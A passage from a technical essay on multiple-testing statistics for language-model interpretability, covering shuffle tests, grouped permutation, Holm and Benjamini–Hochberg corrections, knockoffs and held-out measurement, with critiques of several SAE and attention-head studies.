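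With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), or 0.001 with 999 shuffles. If none of the 999 shuffles reaches the real score, the researcher should report 0.001, however far the real score is above the shuffled maxima. She can get a smaller p-value only by doing more shuffles.

People often use *b*/*B* instead, which can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of testing 30,000 genes separately with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will get a p-value of zero and stay significant after any correction, because multiplying zero by 30,000 gives zero.

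Adding the 1 solves this problem, but testing features separately then takes at least 491,519 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 features. The max-statistic test can reach 0.05 with only 19 shuffles because it makes a single comparison for the whole scan. In practice 19 is too few, since the result would depend heavily on which shuffles came up. With 999 shuffles, a match whose true p-value is 0.05 will usually get an estimated p-value between 0.036 and 0.064.

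### A test on Qwen3-1.7B

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied the test to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They gave it 20 introspective prompts, such as asking what fascinates it, and 20 practical ones, such as questions about recipes and car repairs, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then compared 1,633 introspective answers that used at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "meaning", with 1,994 practical answers that used none of them. For each of about 32,000 features, they averaged its activation over each answer and took the difference between the two groups.

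With the real labels, the largest difference was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 3.34, and never reached 31.55. The p-value is therefore 1/201, or just under 0.005, the smallest that 200 shuffles can give.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked the features by a standardised score, which divides each feature's difference by the spread of the differences across all features. They didn't use this score for the shuffles because shuffling makes the differences smaller for nearly all features. The spread therefore shrinks too, and dividing by it cancels much of that reduction. If shuffling made every difference 20 times smaller, the standardised scores would stay the same. In their data, the standardised score even looked larger under random labels than under the real ones.

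Another drawback of raw differences is that they favour features with large activations. In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scan, the first and tenth features separate failures from successes almost equally well, but the raw difference is 21 times larger for the first. A real match with a raw difference as small as the tenth's could easily stay below the threshold. This reduces the power of the test on Qwen3-1.7B but doesn't make it invalid.

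Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, recommend a statistic that has the same null distribution for every candidate, such as a correlation or a t-statistic. Both divide a feature's difference by its own variability, so the cancellation doesn't occur. Very sparse features still raise the threshold for all the others, because they reach extreme correlations by chance more often. It seems sensible to drop features that are active on only a handful of prompts, as long as the researcher does so before looking at the labels.

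The larger problem with the 200 shuffles is that they moved single answers, even though each prompt had produced 100 of them.

### Prompts that belong together

Shuffling is valid only if, under the null, every shuffled order of the labels is as likely as the real one, a condition called exchangeability. It fails when prompts share a template, an object or a conversation, because those prompts tend to have similar activations and similar labels. The researcher then has to keep each group's labels together when shuffling.

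Suppose 200 prompts come from eight templates, 25 from each. For reasons unrelated to any feature, the model fails every prompt from four of the templates and answers every other prompt correctly. Each of 16,384 features responds only to the wording of the template, and is active on every prompt from four randomly chosen templates and on no others. There are 70 ways to choose four templates out of eight, so about 234 features will match the failures perfectly.

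If the researcher shuffles the labels of individual prompts, the best feature typically agrees with about 57% of the shuffled labels, compared with 100% of the real ones. With 999 shuffles she gets a p-value of 0.001, and with 999,999 she would get one in a million. If she instead shuffles the labels of whole templates, each shuffle marks four templates as "failed". Whichever four are marked, some feature matches them perfectly, so every shuffled maximum equals the real one and the p-value is 1. Even for a single feature chosen in advance, the p-value would be no lower than 1/70, or about 0.014. Her 200 prompts give her only eight observations about prompts in general, one per template.

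Shuffling single prompts correctly tests whether the feature predicts failure on these eight templates. It does, and it would keep doing so on new prompts written from them. But she has no reason to expect it to work on a ninth template, and a claim about why the model fails usually has to cover more than the templates she happened to write.

This mistake has produced false findings in real data. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, looked for links between body size and the thickness or area of the cortex in about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. When they shuffled people freely, four small brain regions were significant after correction for the whole brain. When they allowed only shuffles that respected family structure, none were. In their simulations, free shuffling gave too many false positives only when both quantities ran in families.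 Feature scans risk the same error because activations and failures both tend to be similar among examples built from the same template.

The shuffle test for the four heads in *Borrowed Geometry* may have a milder version of the problem. Three of the heads are in the same layer. If heads in the same layer tend to have similar copying scores, shuffling the scores among all 192 heads makes the coincidence look rarer than it was.

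For Qwen3-1.7B, the prompt decided which group an answer could belong to, so the researchers should have shuffled labels across the 40 prompts. They do account for this dependence elsewhere in the paper, by resampling whole prompts. If a feature's activation varies much more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt, the typical shuffled maximum could be as much as nine times higher, or around 13. This rough estimate is still less than half of 31.55, so the association would probably hold, though by a much smaller margin than the original comparison suggests.

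Shuffling groups also limits how small the p-value can get. With six templates, three of which fail, there are only 20 arrangements, so even a perfect match can't get a p-value below 0.05. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the eight objects in their prompts do not behave exchangeably. Since one object accounts for most of the failures, shuffling whole objects could hardly bring the p-value below 1 in 8. Lowering that limit would require more objects rather than more prompts with the same eight.

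If each template has both failures and successes, it is better to shuffle the labels within each template. Every shuffle then keeps each template's failure rate, so a feature that responds only to the template has no advantage with the real labels. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* goes further and swaps labels only within matched pairs. Each distinct pair doubles the number of arrangements, so five pairs allow 32 and ten allow 1,024. Copies of the same pair don't count because they add no new information.

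When it is unclear whether prompts are independent, shuffling groups is usually safer. Winkler and colleagues found that it reduced power only slightly when the data were independent, although the loss was larger in some of their smallest datasets.

### What a low p-value establishes

If the researcher shuffled the right groups and got a low p-value, she can conclude that at least one feature is associated with the labels. This may be a weak conclusion, because the null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to anything in the activations. Shuffling breaks the link between failure and everything about the prompt, not only the feature, so a feature that matches failure only through a confound can easily score higher than the matches found with shuffled labels.

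Few people would have believed the null hypothesis in the Qwen3-1.7B test, since answers about consciousness obviously differ from instructions for changing a tyre. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had also picked the introspective answers because they used philosophical vocabulary, so a feature that responds to the word "consciousness" would pass. The test rules out luck, but their case that particular features matter rests on the steering experiments that followed.

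*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* similarly states that rejecting the null in its own test does not prove that the selected mechanism is the only one, that its causal role holds everywhere, or that the researcher's description of it is right. A network with random weights can also beat shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the harder cases to be effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with such a network.

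A high p-value doesn't show that the features are unrelated to the behaviour, because a scan of a few hundred prompts can easily miss a weak association.

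## Correcting a whole list of matches

A low p-value from the shuffle test shows that at least one feature is associated with the behaviour. Researchers often want to report many features, so they also need to know how much of the list is likely to be wrong. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025), which uses SAE features to find out what people write about in economics experiments, gives an example of an uncorrected list. Suppose an experiment changes how often 100 out of 10,000 features appear in the answers, and an economist tests every feature at p < 0.05. Even if she finds all 100, she will also pick up about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected features, so 83% of her discoveries will be false.

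### Two error rates

The two corrections in the salmon study control different error rates. If a researcher reports *R* matches and *V* of them are false, the family-wise error rate is the probability that *V* is at least 1. The false discovery rate (FDR), proposed by Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, is the average of *V*/*R* over many repetitions of the study, counting *V*/*R* as zero when *R* is zero. If every null hypothesis is true, as in the dead salmon, the two rates are equal because every reported match is false. Controlling the FDR at 5% then also limits the probability of reporting any false match to 5%. When some matches are real, the FDR is lower than the family-wise error rate, so controlling it allows a more lenient threshold.

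The family-wise error rate suits a paper that will make a separate claim about each feature, since each false match means a false claim. The false discovery rate (FDR) suits a shortlist for further experiments, where wasting one ablation in twenty does little harm. But the FDR applies only to the whole list. If the researcher reports 100 features and then writes about the five with the most interesting descriptions, all five could be false matches.

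Carlson prefers something in between: controlling the probability of *k* or more false matches. A researcher can do this with the shuffle test by choosing *k* in advance and recording the *k*-th highest score from each shuffle instead of the highest. Carlson proves that a related resampling method works when *k* is small, and suggests checking the choice of *k* by running the analysis on randomly assigned labels. If the analysis often yields many more than *k* features on those labels, *k* is too large.

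### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on ten p-values

Both procedures start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, controls the family-wise error rate. For ten features and a limit of 5%, it works like this:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/10.
2. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/9, the one after that with 0.05/8, and so on.
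3. Stop at the first failure. Accept only the features before it.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR:

1. Give the *i*-th smallest p-value the threshold *i* × 0.05/10.
2. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its own threshold.
3. Accept that feature and every feature before it.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Survives Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Survives Benjamini–Hochberg |
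|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0053 | 0.0063 | yes | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0110 | 0.0071 | no | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.0083 | no | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.0100 | no | 0.030 | yes |
| 7 | 0.0420 | 0.0125 | no | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.0890 | 0.0167 | no | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.3400 | 0.0250 | no | 0.045 | no |
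| 10 | 0.7100 | 0.0500 | no | 0.050 | no |

Seven features are significant at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, two with Bonferroni correction, three with Holm and six with Benjamini–Hochberg. The fifth feature misses its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold but still counts as significant because the sixth meets its threshold.

To see why Holm's thresholds can safely rise, suppose three of the ten features are really associated with the behaviour. The chance that any of the other seven has a p-value at or below 0.05/7 is at most 5%. If none does, the procedure accepts none of the seven. The first of them comes up at step four at the latest, where the threshold is 0.05/7, and earlier thresholds are lower, so the procedure stops there if it hasn't already. This holds however the features are related. Holm never accepts fewer features than Bonferroni, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni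 for a list.

Benjamini–Hochberg works by estimating how many matches are false. If the p-value threshold is *t*, at most about *m* × *t* of *m* candidates will pass by chance, so the false share of a list of *R* features is at most about *m* × *t*/*R*. Setting *t* = *qR*/*m* keeps that share to at most about *q*, the target FDR.

The difference between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg matters much more in a large scan. With 24,576 features, Holm's threshold is only 0.4% looser after 100 features have been accepted than at the start. If 100 features survive Benjamini–Hochberg, their threshold is 100 times Bonferroni's. With 300 prompts, that lowers the required correlation from 0.27 to about 0.21. If the researcher gets each feature's p-value by shuffling, about 5,000 shuffles can be enough to resolve this threshold, compared with nearly 500,000 for Bonferroni.

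A drawback is that strong matches loosen the threshold for weak ones. In the table, the sixth feature would fail without the other five. Adding features that are certain to match, such as ones that respond to a word in the behaviour's definition, therefore makes it easier for chance matches to get onto the list.

### When features rise and fall together

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence, which roughly requires that a high score for an unrelated feature never make high scores for other features less likely. SAE features can easily break this condition, since one feature may tend to be active when another is not. Carlson considers the dependence between features too complicated for any such assumption.

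Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that is valid under any dependence between the tests, which divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. The divisor is 2.9 for ten features, and only two features in the table would pass, fewer than under Holm. For 24,576 features the divisor is 10.7, so a researcher who wants an FDR of 5% would have to run the ordinary procedure at about 0.5%.

The ordinary procedure can exceed its FDR target when bell-curve scores are correlated, even if the tests are two-sided, meaning that they count both positive and negative associations. Many statisticians had believed for two decades that this could not happen, until *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gave a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. In the counterexample, 96% of the tests are null, and a shared influence pushes their scores one way and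 the scores of the real effects the other. With a target of 1%, the FDR is above 1.04%.

That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026) found larger ones in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*. With a target of 10%, the FDR can reach at least 12.1% for two-sided tests and 15.2% for one-sided tests. The ratio of the FDR to its target can grow without limit as the target shrinks, although it grows very slowly in Lei's examples. Lei built these examples to be as bad as possible, so I would not expect the FDR in an ordinary feature scan to be far above the target.

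The variation around that average is a more practical problem. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* give an extreme example in which all the tests are identical and every null hypothesis is true. With a target of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reports nothing nine times out of ten and reports every test the rest of the time. The FDR is exactly 10%, but whenever the procedure reports any matches, all of them are false. Real features overlap less, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree when large groups of them pass or fail together.

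### Model-X knockoffs

A feature can correlate with the behaviour simply because it tends to be active alongside another feature that carries the relevant information. The procedures above would count it as a real match. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) developed Model-X knockoffs for a stricter standard, under which a feature is a real match only if it adds information about the behaviour beyond what all the other features provide. A feature that adds none is null, however strongly it correlates.

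A feature can also be uncorrelated with failure without being null. Suppose the model fails only when exactly one of two features is active, and each is active on a random half of the prompts. Neither feature correlates with failure on its own, but together they predict it perfectly.

The researcher makes a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature without looking at the labels. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged, so each copy has the same relationship to the other features as its original does. Shuffling a feature's activations among the prompts would not achieve this, because the shuffled copy would lose the original's correlation with the features that matter. Even a null feature could then easily match the labels better than its copy.

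She then fits one model that predicts the labels from all the originals and copies together. A common choice is a regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients towards zero. For each feature, she calculates

*W* = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|.

If a feature is null, nothing distinguishes it from its copy, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of *W* for null features behave like independent fair coins. The number of features with *W* at or below −*t* is therefore an estimate, usually somewhat too high, of how many null features have *W* at or above *t*. The knockoff+ threshold is the smallest *t* for which

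(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

For example, if 40 features have *W* of at least 0.2 and three have *W* of −0.2 or less, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, which just meets a target of 0.1. Because of the extra 1, the method must report at least ten features or none at this target, so it can't help when only two or three matter.

The method guarantees that the FDR is at most *q*, for any number of prompts and features and any relationship between the features and the labels. It requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the features and to draw her prompts independently from one population. Candès and colleagues argue that knowing the distribution is realistic when unlabelled data are plentiful. With a language model, she can record activations on as much text as she likes, but describing the joint distribution of thousands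 of sparse features is still hard.

### 129 features for film reviews

Enkhbayar used knockoffs to test the 512 most active of 32,768 features against the sentiment of film reviews. The features came from one layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which read 4,096 sentences labelled positive or negative. The labels describe the text, not the model's behaviour. A penalised regression on the 512 features and their knockoff copies gave each feature a *W*. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold for *W* was 0.158, which selected 129 features.

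Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The 75% figure does not follow, because failing to reject a null hypothesis is not a discovery, as Holm had already pointed out. In Enkhbayar's results, *W* was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. Null features should split about evenly between these groups, so doubling the 180 gives a rough upper estimate of 360 null features, or 70%. The real number could be much smaller, since *W* is often zero or negative for weakly informative features too.

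The way Enkhbayar made the copies could also cause the test to miss real features. The method gives every feature the same covariance gap from its copy, and the most redundant combination of features limits that gap. Candès and colleagues warn that with many features this makes originals nearly indistinguishable from their copies, so the test has very little power. For example, if two of the 512 features were near-duplicates, a feature with a variance of 1 could have a correlation of about 0.996 with its copy.

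Enkhbayar also suggests researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the guarantee limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions of the study, so the share in this particular list could be higher than 10%. Enkhbayar also drew the random copies with a single seed, and another draw would probably have led to a somewhat different list.

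Even the average is uncertain, because the copies came from a bell-curve model fitted to the features' means and covariances. Enkhbayar claims in the introduction that the method assumes nothing about normality, but the abstract correctly describes the bell curve as a surrogate for the real distribution. One of the ten highest-ranked features is active on only 5% of sentences. A bell-curve copy of such a feature is almost never exactly zero, so swapping the two changes the joint distribution. A null feature might then beat its copy more than half the time. For instance, its on-off pattern, which the copy lacks, could help the regression approximate a curved relationship between sentiment and some other feature. Candès and colleagues found in simulations that knockoffs often tolerate an approximate distribution, but that doesn't show how well they work for features this sparse.

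Several of the supporting numbers are weaker than they look:

- The average *W* of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of *W* among the rest, and Enkhbayar describes ratios above 2 or 3 as meaningful. But the features were chosen for their high *W*. Taking the top quarter of pure bell-curve noise would give a ratio of about 2.
- The regression classified 77.4% of the sentences correctly, but these were the same sentences used to fit it. If it had all 1,024 originals and copies as inputs, as the main text says, an unpenalised linear classifier of that size would get about 72% right on 4,096 random labels.
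- Enkhbayar interprets the five features with the most negative *W* as misleading patterns. Null features get a negative *W* half the time, so these may simply be the unluckiest of several hundred coins.

Many of the selected features probably carry real information about sentiment. But the test only checked whether each feature added information beyond the other 511, so a feature may have been selected because it correlates with a rarer one that the activity filter removed. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, a feature can also carry information about sentiment without causally affecting the model's output.

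### Associations too small to matter

So far, the null hypothesis has been that an association is exactly zero, which is rarely true of a feature in a trained model. Failed prompts differ slightly from successful ones in length, topic and vocabulary, and most features respond a little to at least one of these. With enough prompts, nearly every feature will be statistically significant, and no correction for multiple testing will prevent this because the associations are real.

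A feature whose correlation with failure is 0.01 explains one ten-thousandth of the variation in failure. With about 310,000 independent prompts, it would have an 80% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold for a scan of 24,576 features. Its p-value could be far below one in a million, and the feature would still explain almost none of the variation in failure.

A minimum-effect test replaces the null hypothesis of zero association with the hypothesis that the association is no larger than some value the researcher would care about. Suppose she chooses a correlation of 0.1 and has 10,000 independent prompts. The ordinary Bonferroni threshold is then a correlation of about 0.05, but she needs to observe about 0.15 to show that the true correlation exceeds 0.1. She can still use Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg on the resulting p-values, since Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that null hypotheses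 covering a range of values cause no special difficulty.

She should choose the minimum before she sees the scores, preferably in units meaningful for the behaviour, such as a difference of five percentage points in the failure rate. Shuffled labels can't provide the p-values directly, because they simulate an association of zero rather than a small one. She can instead calculate a confidence interval for each feature, adjusted for the number of features, and keep those whose whole interval lies beyond the minimum.

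### Fifty copies of one feature

When several near-duplicate features represent one concept, it is unclear what counts as one discovery. Candès and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where a variant may match a disease only because it sits near the variant that affects the disease. Geneticists often treat such a match as useful because it points to the region, but then they are reporting regions while controlling the FDR for variants, and the two error rates can be very different.

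Suppose a scan of 24,576 features contains 50 near-copies of one feature that is strongly associated with failure, and every other feature is unrelated to failure and independent of the rest. With a target false discovery rate of 5%, Benjamini–Hochberg will accept all 50. This loosens the threshold enough that it also accepts between two and three chance matches on average. About 5% of the accepted features are then false, which meets the target. But the 50 near-copies represent only one concept, so the list contains one real discovery and two or three false ones, and most of the concepts on it are false matches.

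Knockoffs have the opposite problem. If two features are exact duplicates, neither adds anything once we know the other, so both are null and a perfect knockoff test would select neither. The concept could disappear from the list even though it predicts the behaviour perfectly. If the features differ slightly, one or both can be non-null, but the test will have little power to detect this.

A sensible remedy is to group similar features before looking at the labels, then test the groups. Enkhbayar suggests a related approach for future work, selecting groups first and then looking for individual features within them. The number of groups depends on how similar two features must be to count as one, so the researcher should fix that cutoff in advance. The researcher should also report the number of groups along with the number of features, because 129 features in twelve groups would be a very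 different finding from 129 separate concepts.

### How often interpretability papers correct

Interpretability papers have used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure since at least 2021, when Hod, Filan and colleagues applied it at the 5% level in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested whether clusters of neurons in image classifiers were more important or more coherent than random groups, and corrected across networks and methods rather than across individual neurons.

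More recent papers use different corrections. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi corrected for all 24,576 features in their GPT-2 scan, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared their best feature with the best from shuffled labels. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately within each of eleven tasks. According to Benjamini and Yekutieli, this also controls the FDR across all the tasks if each task has many features and at least some real associations. A task with no real associations can raise the overall FDR because any matches it adds are false.

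These papers don't show that correction is normal practice. Enkhbayar writes that the field mostly relies on manual inspection of features, arbitrary cutoffs and uncorrected correlations. Guo and colleagues report that researchers usually rank features by correlations, differences between averages or separate tests. Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain imaging studies made corrections, but neither Enkhbayar nor Guo and colleagues did the same for this field, so the share is unknown.

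## Measuring the winner again on fresh prompts, seeds and dictionaries

A researcher who has corrected for searching many candidates knows whether a match is too strong to be luck, but not how strong it is. The winner's score tends to overstate the true association because she chose the winner for its high score. This bias, called the winner's curse, affects real matches as well as false ones. The usual remedy is to measure the winner again on held-out data, meaning prompts not used to choose it.

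### How far a winning score falls

Suppose none of 24,576 features is related to failure, and a researcher splits 300 independent prompts into two halves. On the first half, the best feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.33 with failure. On the second half, the same feature's correlation will be zero on average, and between −0.16 and 0.16 in 95% of cases.

A combination of winners can look much better than any single one. Suppose she takes the 100 best features from the first half, flips the sign of those with negative correlations, puts them on the same scale and averages them. Each correlates with failure at only about 0.26 on that half, but their average correlates at about 0.93. Averaging cancels most of the noise in the features but keeps their chance agreement with the labels. On the second half, the combined score also predicts failure no better than chance.

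Real effects also tend to look smaller when measured again. Suppose a feature's true correlation is 0.2 and she scans all 300 prompts, which puts the Bonferroni threshold at 0.27. The feature can pass only if chance raises its measured correlation by at least 0.07. This happens about 10% of the time, and the correlation she then sees averages 0.29. If she plans a follow-up to detect a correlation of 0.29, she will use about 90 prompts and miss the real effect half the time. With 1,200 prompts in the original scan, the threshold would be about 0.14, the feature would nearly always pass, and its measured correlation would average about 0.2.

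### Double dipping in brain imaging

Brain imagers have argued about this problem. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. Both measurements are noisy, so they estimated that even a perfect underlying relationship would usually give a correlation of at most about 0.75.

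Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had chosen voxels because they correlated with the personality or emotion measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues tried this on pure noise from 10 simulated people with 10,000 voxels each, and got very high correlations. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten days of trading and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska.

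Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but blamed small samples and strict thresholds more than the reuse of data. The two explanations are compatible, because reusing the data causes the bias, and the sample size and threshold determine how large it is, as in the example with a true correlation of 0.2.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called selecting a result and measuring it on the same data "double dipping". They checked 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57. They did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result.

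One of their experiments shows that splitting the data offers no protection if the selection has already used all of it. People in a scanner looked at pictures and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team chose voxels using every scanning run, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It identified both the task and the type of picture with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis also reached over 90% on random numbers. When the team chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of picture fell to about 75% and remained significant.

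Double dipping can also create false differences. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the region because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake if she chose a feature because it matched failures in arithmetic, found that it didn't match failures in spelling, and concluded that it was specific to arithmetic. To compare the two tasks fairly, she would need to measure the feature on fresh prompts for both.

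*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a subtler case, in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment. Even if the treatment does nothing, the least active neurons then seem to become more active and the most active ones less active, because some of the initial differences were due to chance. The same would happen to features grouped by their activation before fine-tuning.

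### Splitting the prompts

With a two-way split, the researcher chooses a feature on one half of the prompts and measures it on the other. She can then judge the second score by the threshold for a single test, because she tests only one feature on the second half.

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used this design to check how well SAE features match medical concepts. Experts had labelled the eligibility criteria of 1,000 clinical trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy and allergy. For each attribute, Shen chose the feature that detected it best in half of the trials, then scored that feature on the other half using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. The chosen feature scored above 0.5 for 58 attributes, compared with 5 when Shen searched the model's neurons instead. The SAE had 65,536 features and the model had 4,096 neurons,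 so the SAE had far more chances of a lucky match. Scoring on the held-out half removes the inflation this causes, which makes the comparison much fairer.

The winner's curse may also account for part of the main result in *SAE-Audit*, which uses SAE features to help language models predict how clinical trials will turn out. The paper reports an average gain of 10.6 percentage points across five tasks, but Shen chose the best version of the method for each task using the same trials that the gain was measured on. With one version for all five tasks, the average gain was 9.1 points. Some of the difference may be real, since different tasks could need different versions.

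Splitting the prompts reduces power. If one feature has a true correlation of 0.3 with failure and the rest are unrelated to it, a Bonferroni-corrected scan of all 300 prompts detects that feature about 72% of the time. Picking the best feature on one half and testing it on the other detects the real one only about 31% of the time, mostly because an unrelated feature often wins the first half. Testing the best 20 features on the second half, with a correction for 20 tests, raises this to about 50%. Brain imagers often have to accept that loss, but an interpretability researcher can usually scan all her prompts and then write new ones for the measurement.

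If a researcher tests several finalists on the held-out half and reports the best, the winner's curse inflates the result again. The best of ten unrelated features typically reaches a correlation of 0.15 on 150 prompts. A three-way split avoids this by using one set of prompts to screen the candidates, a second to rank the survivors, and a third to measure the final choice.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used this design on Pythia language models. Early in training, these models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with a preference for John over Mary. Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads that cause the mistake:

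1. On one set of prompts, they replaced the output of each head in turn. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the probability of the correct name and its lead over the other names. In the released model with 160 million parameters, 21 of 144 heads qualified.
2. They ranked those heads on a second set of prompts and froze the set.
3. They divided the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups with nothing in common. One group supplied the average outputs that would replace the heads' own outputs, and the other measured the effect.

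Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Replacing the 21 heads raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.13. In three other models the increase was between 0.18 and 0.38, and the intervals were all above zero, though one was only barely so.

The evidence comes almost entirely from the third step. If replacing a head were equally likely to help or hurt each measure, at least a quarter of the 144 heads, or 36, would pass the first step by luck, but only 21 passed. The ranking step removed none of those 21.

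Dahiya and Blondin also searched for the point in training where the model did worst, and the point they found could also be a result of chance. They therefore chose it with one set of names and checked it with another. The model did worst at the same point with both sets.

### When there are too few prompts to split

Cross-fitting uses every prompt both to select and to measure. The researcher selects a feature on half A of the prompts and measures it on half B, then selects on B and measures on A, and averages the two measurements. If she selects a different feature on each half, the average describes how well her search tends to work rather than how well a particular feature matches.

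Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, make the same distinction for people who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. Their method freezes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions into two parts, one used to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In their main experiments, a prompt with 80% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 70%, so the result is closer to the average performance of the shortlist than to that of its best prompt. They use smooth weights because their proof doesn't directly cover a rule that always picks the top scorer.

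Another option is to use all the data both to choose the winner and to test it, then correct the result for the selection. Statisticians often use "selective inference" in this narrower sense. Suppose the features are independent, the winner has a score of *z* = 4.9 and the runner-up has 4.0. The winner had to beat 4.0 to be chosen, so the corrected p-value is the probability that an unrelated feature scoring above 4.0 also scores above 4.9, which is about 1.5%. If the runner-up has 4.7, the corrected p-value is 37%, even though 4.9 passes the Bonferroni threshold in both cases. This simple version is therefore weak for SAEs, where the runner-up is often a near-copy of the winner.

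*Neural Networks beyond explainability* (2022) applies selective inference to a neural network that finds short patterns in biological sequences. Training a one-layer network of this kind is equivalent to choosing the patterns most strongly associated with an outcome. There are infinitely many possible patterns, so the method replaces them with a large finite grid and uses random sampling to correct for this selection. The paper also compares the method's power and speed with those of a simple data split.

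Selective inference requires an exact description of how the researcher chose the winner. A split works even if she chose partly by reading feature descriptions and following a hunch, as long as she didn't look at the held-out prompts. When new prompts are easy to get, a split is usually the better choice.

### What to freeze, and which prompts to hold out

Before she opens the held-out data, the researcher should write down:

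- the SAE and the feature, including whether high activation should go with failure or success;
- the token positions, the way of reducing them to one number per prompt, and any activation cutoff;
- the definition of failure and the rules for excluding prompts;
- the score, the threshold for success, and the number of prompts or the rule for stopping.

If she changes any of these after a disappointing result, the held-out prompts become part of the search and she needs new ones.

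The held-out prompts should also use new templates and words, because a random split of templated prompts puts near-copies of the same prompt in both halves. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* treated related measurements as independent, and suspected that another 36% did too.

In the earlier example, where the model failed on four of eight templates, about 234 features matched the failures perfectly by luck. If the researcher splits the prompts at random, all 234 will match perfectly on both halves. If she instead selects features on four templates and holds out the other four, with two failing templates in each group, about 1,400 features will match perfectly on the first four. On the held-out four, these features will agree with the outcome only half the time on average, but one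 in six will still match perfectly because four templates are too few for a convincing test. Using new templates and words also removes some confounds, but others, such as prompt length, can survive any split.

### Checking the results as they come in

If a researcher tests a single feature at p < 0.05 but checks after each tenth of the data and stops as soon as the result is significant, her chance of a false positive is about 19%. A confidence sequence prevents this. It is a series of confidence intervals, one after each new prompt, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. She can therefore check as often as she likes and stop at any point.

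Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies confidence sequences to experiments that intervene on a model. The method starts by stating exactly what the experiment estimates, which statisticians call the estimand. Here it is

θ = the average of *Y* over a stated distribution of prompts and a stated distribution of interventions,

where *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. For example, a researcher might corrupt a prompt by changing a name, which weakens the model's preference for the correct answer, and then copy the activations of a few heads from the original prompt into the corrupted run. *Y* is the share of the lost preference that this restores, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

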